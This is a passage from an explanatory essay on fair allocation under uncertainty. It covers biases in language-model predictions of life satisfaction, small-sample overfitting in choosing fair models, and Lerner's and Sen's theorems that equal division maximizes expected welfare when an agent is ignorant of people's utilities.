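In the life satisfaction study, the models' errors varied widely between countries and tended to be greater in those with lower incomes and less internet access, about which the models had probably seen less text. The models also underestimated how much satisfaction differed between countries. After accounting for individual traits, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below that of the United States to 1.0 above it, but the predicted differences were mostly within half a point. The models overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, and tended to underestimate it in Latin America.

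A maximin agent that used these predictions to find the least satisfied country could easily overlook Ethiopia or Zimbabwe. The errors would distort a global average less, partly because those for Africa and Latin America have opposite signs. If the agent overestimates the satisfaction of a group that makes up 5% of the population by 2 points, the average is too high by only 0.1, but the estimated minimum can be too high by 2 points if the worst-off people belong to that group.

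But uneven errors can also distort the utilitarian sum, because it depends on how much people would gain. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in poorer countries than in richer ones, yet all four models predicted nearly the same slope in both. If these slopes reflect what extra income does for people, a utilitarian agent using these models to decide where to send money would underestimate the benefit in poorer countries, even if the models predicted each country's average satisfaction correctly.

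Telling the model about its mistake only partly corrected it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave Claude a research finding that average life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere. Its predictions for the four African countries fell but were still too high. Its predictions also changed for countries that the text hadn't mentioned, including some in Latin America, so an agent that corrects one bias this way should recheck its other predictions.

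### Why a choice can look fair on the data

Uneven data can also mislead an agent that measures people directly and without bias. This is the overfitting Cousins warns about. The model that does best on a sample partly fits chance variation in that sample, which is larger for small groups.

Suppose a planner has data on 5,000 members of a majority and 50 members of a minority. Each of ten models classifies 80% of the majority correctly but only 70% of the minority. With a sample of 50, each model's measured accuracy for the minority has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten measurements is about 80% on average. The model that looks best for the minority therefore typically appears about equally accurate for both groups, although it is actually 10 points less accurate for the minority.

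An eleventh model is right for 75% of each group. It is the best choice under maximin over groups, because the other ten are right for only 70% of the minority. But a planner that maximizes the lower of the two measured accuracies will reject it about 95% of the time, because at least one of the other ten will almost always have a measured accuracy above 75% for both groups. If the models were tested on 5,000 people from each group, the planner would almost always choose the eleventh.

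The same data are good enough for a utilitarian. If the minority makes up 1% of the population, overestimating its accuracy by 10 points raises the estimated average by only 0.1 points. Maximin depends on the estimate for the minority alone, which has a margin of error of about 13 points at 95% confidence, compared with 1 point for the majority.

Cousins's remedy is to collect enough data from each group, if necessary by sampling in rounds until the margins of error are small enough. To know the model's accuracy for the minority as precisely as for the majority, the planner would need data from about 6,600 minority members. That is more than it needs from the majority, because results vary more when a model is right 70% of the time than when it is right 80%. Similarly, if someone tries many prompts for a digital twin and keeps the one that does best for the worst-predicted group, part of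 that prompt's apparent fairness may be luck unless they check it on new people from the group.

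## What should an agent choose when it knows almost nothing about people's utilities?

Suppose the agent lacks even the information a poor digital twin would give it about each person. It knows that some people get more utility from a given amount of money than others do, but not which people. The economist Abba Lerner concluded in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that income should be divided equally in this case, even if the only aim is to maximize total utility.

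A utilitarian who knew everyone's utilities would usually choose differently. Meade (1945) explains in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"* that a given income produces the largest total utility when its marginal utility, the utility of one more unit, is the same for everyone. People who get more utility out of money then receive more of it. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, mentions an interpretation on which equal marginal utilities amount to equal treatment of everyone's interests. But an agent can't equalize marginal utilities that it doesn't know.

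### Ten units for two people

An agent has 10 units of some good to divide between Ana and Ben. One of them gets a utility of $\sqrt{x}$ from $x$ units and the other gets $2\sqrt{x}$. If the agent knows that Ben gets $2\sqrt{x}$, it maximizes the sum of their utilities by giving him 8 units and Ana 2. Under maximin, it gives Ana 8 units and Ben 2, because Ana needs 8 units to be as well off as Ben is with 2.

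| Units for Ana and Ben | Total if Ben has $2\sqrt{x}$ | Total if Ana has $2\sqrt{x}$ | Minimum if Ben has $2\sqrt{x}$ | Minimum if Ana has $2\sqrt{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 7.07 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 5 and 5 | 6.71 | 6.71 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 8 and 2 | 5.66 | 7.07 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

If both cases are equally likely, either unequal division has an expected total of 6.36 and an expected minimum of 2.12. Equal division is better on both measures. This example illustrates Lerner's reasoning, which Friedman (1947) quotes at length in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*. Moving away from equality without knowing people's utilities is as likely to help as to harm, but the loss is larger than the gain. Moving three units from Ana to Ben raises the total by 0.36 if Ben has $2\sqrt{x}$ and lowers it by 1.05 if Ana does.

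So the sum and maximin agree when the agent is ignorant, although they disagree completely when it is fully informed. Maximin loses more from the ignorance, since equal division falls 21% short of the best possible minimum but only 5% short of the best possible total. The sum of logarithms loses nothing, because stretching a person's utilities doesn't affect its choice, and it would choose 5 and 5 with full knowledge too.

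### The general theorem

Lerner argued for the sum only. Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, extended the result to many other rules, and Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, sets out the assumptions of that version:

- There is a fixed total $T$ to divide among $n$ people.
- There are $n$ utility functions $U_1, \dots, U_n$, one for each person, and all of them are concave.
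- Group welfare $W$ is an increasing, symmetric and concave function of people's utilities. (Symmetric means that it doesn't matter who has which utility.)
- Every way of matching the utility functions to the people is equally likely.

Equal division then maximizes expected group welfare. The utilitarian sum satisfies the third assumption because a linear function counts as concave. The minimum and the prioritarian sums satisfy it too. This result doesn't cover leximin because no function $W$ represents it.

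An agent that can't tell people apart assigns each of them the same expected utility function, the average of the $n$ functions. Because each function is concave, the average is too, so moving a unit from someone with more to someone with less never lowers expected total utility.

For the other rules, let $Y_j$ be the amount that goes to whoever has the function $U_j$. The agent doesn't know who that is, so $Y_j$ is random, and its expected value is $T/n$. Write $F(Y)$ for the group's welfare, $W(U_1(Y_1), \dots, U_n(Y_n))$. Because $W$ is increasing and concave and the utility functions are concave, $F$ is concave, and the average value of a concave function is never higher than its value at the average:

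$$\mathbb{E}[F(Y)] \;\le\; F(\mathbb{E}[Y]) \;=\; F\!\left(\tfrac{T}{n}, \dots, \tfrac{T}{n}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the group's welfare under equal division, which is the same whoever has which function.

The proof works under a weaker form of the fourth assumption, in which each function is equally likely to belong to each person but some complete matchings may be more likely than others.

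### Does ignorance make the matchings equally likely?

Critics have mostly attacked the fourth assumption, because an agent with no idea who has which utility function also has no evidence that the possibilities are equally likely. The economist Ian Little wrote in 1950, in a passage that Stewart quotes, that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." J. de V. Graaff made the same complaint a few years later.

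Friedman repaired the argument by replacing ignorance with the assumption that income is statistically unrelated to people's capacity to enjoy it. If people are sorted into classes with identical utility functions, every class then has the same average income. Within a class, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one adds more utility than it removes, so incomes within each class should be equal. Since the classes have the same average, everyone ends up with the same income. This works well for a country but is little help with Ana and Ben, because each of them is a class of one, and assuming equal averages already assumes equal division.

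An agent can also make the probabilities equal by tossing a coin to decide who gets 8 units and who gets 2. The expected total is then 6.36 whatever the facts are, so equal division is better than any unequal division assigned by a fair lottery. The only remaining case is an agent that wants to give Ben more without a lottery and won't estimate how likely it is to be right.

Sen's second theorem covers this case. Instead of equal probabilities, it assumes that any person might have any of the utility functions, and that no utility function falls without limit. The agent judges each division by the group's welfare under the worst possible matching of utility functions to people, which is maximin over states. Equal division is again a best choice. It gives the same welfare under every matching, while an unequal division gives no more than that on average across all the matchings, so at least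 one matching must make the unequal division no better than equal division. In the example, the worst total is 6.71 for equal division and 5.66 for the unequal ones.

McManus, Walton and colleagues (1972), in *Distributional Equality and Aggregate Utility*, wanted to give Lerner's theorem a sound logical basis after Lerner and two critics had rejected each other's proofs. They too concluded that equal probabilities are not needed.

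The rule has the usual drawback of maximin over states, which is that it ignores how probable each state is. Even if the agent is 99% sure that Ben has $2\sqrt{x}$, the rule divides the units equally, although giving Ben 8 units and the other person 2 would yield an expected total utility of 7.06.

### How good must a guess be?

Most agents are somewhere between ignorance and knowledge. Suppose the agent has a guess about which of the two people has $2\sqrt{x}$, and the guess is right with probability $p$. If it can only act on the guess in full or divide equally, the break-even points are

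$$p_{\text{sum}} = \frac{6.71 - 5.66}{7.07 - 5.66} \approx 0.74, \qquad p_{\text{maximin}} = \frac{2.24 - 1.41}{2.83 - 1.41} \approx 0.58.$$

A utilitarian agent therefore needs to be right about three times in four for a full bet to be worthwhile, whereas a maximin agent that judges options by the expected minimum needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. The break-even point is always higher for the utilitarian agent, but the gap narrows as the difference between the two people grows. If one person has utility $\sqrt{x}$ and the other $c\sqrt{x}$, then as $c$ increases from 1, the break-even point falls from 75% towards 71% for the utilitarian agent and rises from 50% towards 71% for the maximin agent.

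But the agent can also lean towards its guess without betting everything on it. Under the sum, let $t$ be the number of units for the person whom the agent thinks has $2\sqrt{x}$. The expected total is

$$(1+p)\sqrt{t} + (2-p)\sqrt{10-t}.$$

At $p = 0.6$, the agent treats the two people as if their utilities were $1.6\sqrt{x}$ and $1.4\sqrt{x}$, a form of shrinkage towards the average. The best division then gives the favoured person 5.7 units.

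Under maximin, the favoured person is the one whom the agent thinks has $\sqrt{x}$. As long as nobody gets fewer than 2 units, whoever really has $\sqrt{x}$ is the worst off (or tied), so the expected minimum is

$$p\sqrt{t} + (1-p)\sqrt{10-t}.$$

| Probability that the guess is right | Units for the favoured person, sum | Units for the favoured person, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
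| 60% | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 67% | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 100% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

An agent that maximises the sum of utilities hedges unless it is certain of its guess. An agent that follows maximin stops hedging once its confidence reaches two thirds, when it already gives the favoured person the full 8 units. It never gives that person more than 8, because the other person would then be the worst off even if the guess were right.

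An agent with little confidence in its model of people's utilities loses little by ignoring it and dividing equally. At 60% confidence, the best hedged division raises the expected total from 6.71 under equal division to 6.72, and the expected minimum from 2.24 to 2.28. At 75%, the best division has an expected total of 6.80, compared with 6.71 for equal division and 6.72 for the full bet.

An agent can lose by trusting its guess about people's utilities. A utilitarian agent that believes its guess is right 90% of the time gives the favoured person 7.5 units. If the guess is no better than a coin toss, the expected total utility is 0.23 lower than under equal division. An agent also loses about 0.23 if its guess really is right 90% of the time but it divides equally anyway.

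### Agents that cannot name a probability

An agent may have no value of $p$ to put into these formulas. Stewart represents this complete ignorance by the set of all probability distributions over the matchings, an approach known as imprecise probability. This set excludes no distribution, so the agent isn't claiming that the matchings are equally likely. Each division then has a range of expected welfare, and there are several ways to choose between ranges. All of them reduce to ordinary expected welfare when the set contains only one distribution.

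| Decision rule | A division is admissible if | Is equal division admissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | its lowest expected welfare is the highest available | Yes |
| Γ-maximax | its highest expected welfare is the highest available | Not always |
| E-admissibility | it is best under at least one distribution | Yes |
| E-admissibility, then Γ-maximin | it wins by Γ-maximin among the E-admissible divisions | Yes |
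| Maximality | no other division is better under every distribution | Yes |
| Interval dominance | its highest expected welfare is at least the lowest of every other division | Yes |

So Little and Graaff were wrong that nothing follows from ignorance. But most of these rules also permit unequal divisions. In Stewart's example, an agent divides $100 between two people to maximise the sum of their utilities. One has utility $x$ and the other $\sqrt{x}$, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Equal division gives a total of about 57. Giving one person $99.75 and the other 25 cents gives about 100 if the first person has utility $x$, and about 10 otherwise. This unequal division is best under a probability distribution on which the first person is certain to have utility $x$, so it is E-admissible. Γ-maximax also recommends it, since that rule ranks divisions by their highest possible expected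 total.

In Ana and Ben's case, every division that gives each of them at least 2 units is E-admissible under both the sum and maximin. An agent could defend any of these divisions by citing a value of $p$ for which it is best.

Stewart proves that equal division is the only admissible choice under Γ-maximin if $W$ is strictly quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two different lists of utilities is always better than the worse of the two. If $W$ is strictly concave, equal division is also the only admissible choice under the combined rule. A prioritarian sum meets both conditions, while the ordinary sum and the minimum meet neither. Priority for the worse off therefore strengthens the case for equal division, but only for agents that are also cautious about probabilities. Stewart doesn't try to settle whether agents should be cautious in this way, which is a new form of the old dispute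 about ignorance.

Someone who finds the 25-cent division plainly unfair may conclude that it was a mistake to look for fairness in what an ignorant agent would choose. Stewart allows for this conclusion, and it seems hard to reject if E-admissibility is the right rule.

An agent that starts from the set of all distributions can also never learn, because some distribution in the set will fit any conclusion however much data it collects. Stewart replies that this doesn't matter for a hypothetical choice behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody will learn anything. But an agent that will interview Ana tomorrow needs to be able to learn, so it would do better to start with a narrower set. If it is sure only that its guess is right between 60% and 90% of the time, then by Γ-maximin it should act as if the figure were 60%, and give the favoured person 5.7 units under the sum or 6.9 under maximin.

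### What happens when the ignorance ends

Friedman accepted the theorem, once repaired, and thought it discredited the aim of maximizing total satisfaction. He imagined that somebody invents a way to measure how efficiently people turn income into satisfaction, and finds a hundred Americans so efficient that maximizing the total would require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. He asked whether Lerner would accept that distribution. Friedman argued that Lerner couldn't dismiss the case as impossible, because talk of different capacities is meaningless unless there is a conceivable way to determine them. He concluded that equality is a more fundamental ideal than maximizing total satisfaction.

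This is a strong objection to the sum, but Sen's version of the theorem doesn't depend on the sum. When the agent learns who has which utility function, the person with $\sqrt{x}$ gets 2 of the 10 units under the sum, 5 under the sum of logarithms, 6.1 under the Atkinson rule with $\eta = 2$ and 8 under maximin. Friedman's hundred would get less than other people under maximin. A weaker form of his point still holds. For all of these rules except the sum of logarithms, equal division is a response to ignorance, and the theorem doesn't support the view that equal shares are right in themselves.

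Page (1979), in *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, considers the case where maximizing total utility looks worst. If a severely disabled person gets less satisfaction from a dollar than a healthy person does, maximizing total utility requires taking money from the disabled person and giving it to the healthy one. The political scientist Douglas Rae called this "predatory utilitarianism". Page would presume that everyone has the same utility function for income unless there is strong evidence otherwise, and would compensate people in compelling cases such as physical handicap.

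He also gives reasons other than the agent's ignorance. If people get a larger share for having an unusual capacity for enjoyment, they have an incentive to claim one falsely. And some classical utilitarians believed in such differences on very little evidence, perhaps because it was comforting to think that only the rich could appreciate luxuries. Under maximin, people gain instead by seeming hard to satisfy. In both cases, the agent's guess may be worse than it looks because the people it concerns have influenced it.

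### When there is no fixed total

The theorem compares different ways of sharing the same total, but the total may depend on how it is shared. If everyone gets the same income however much they work, there may be less to divide. Lerner accepted this and said that equality would have to be balanced against incentives. In the example, equal division is better than giving out 8 and 2 at random as long as it keeps the total, originally 10, above 9. If the total falls below 9, the random unequal division has both the higher expected total utility and the higher expected minimum.

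Friedman suggested that the conflict might be milder if a government equalized resources, for example through training or inheritance taxes, instead of redistributing the income people earn from them. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) notes that Lerner's approach can compare only distributions with the same average income, and tries to generalize it.

Many choices also don't include an equal division. Suppose the numbers in our table for A, B and C were units of a good rather than utilities, and the agent had no idea who got how much out of a unit. Option C gives the four people 5, 6, 6 and 6 units, and B gives them 5, 5, 6 and 7. Moving one unit from the person with 7 to a person with 5 turns B into C. When all the matchings are equally likely, such a transfer never lowers expected welfare under any rule the theorem covers, so C is at least as good as B.

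Option A is different because its units add up to 27, while C's add up to 23, so the choice between them depends on how quickly the marginal utility of the good falls. If everyone's utility is some multiple of $\sqrt{x}$, a utilitarian should choose A, since its square roots add up to 9.8 and C's to 9.6. If everyone's utility is some multiple of $\ln x$, C is better. An agent that knows nothing about how people's utilities differ may therefore still need to know the shape their utility functions share.

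The agent also needs to know that marginal utility falls at all. Page finds this assumption reasonable but says there is no hard evidence for it, and points out that it makes gambling hard to explain. The assumption is clearly false for some goods. If there are ten doses of a medicine and Ana and Ben each need eight to recover, giving them five each cures neither.

Page's presumption that people are alike applies to income as a whole, not to particular goods, for which tastes obviously differ. Suppose an agent has ten portions of fish and ten of meat to divide between two people, one of whom eats only fish and the other only meat. If the agent doesn't know who eats which, it can do no better than give each person five portions of each, so half the food is useless to the person who receives it. If the two can trade, each ends up with ten portions of the food they eat. An agent with a poor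 model of people's tastes should therefore give them equal shares of something they can exchange, such as money, and let them use what they know about their own tastes.
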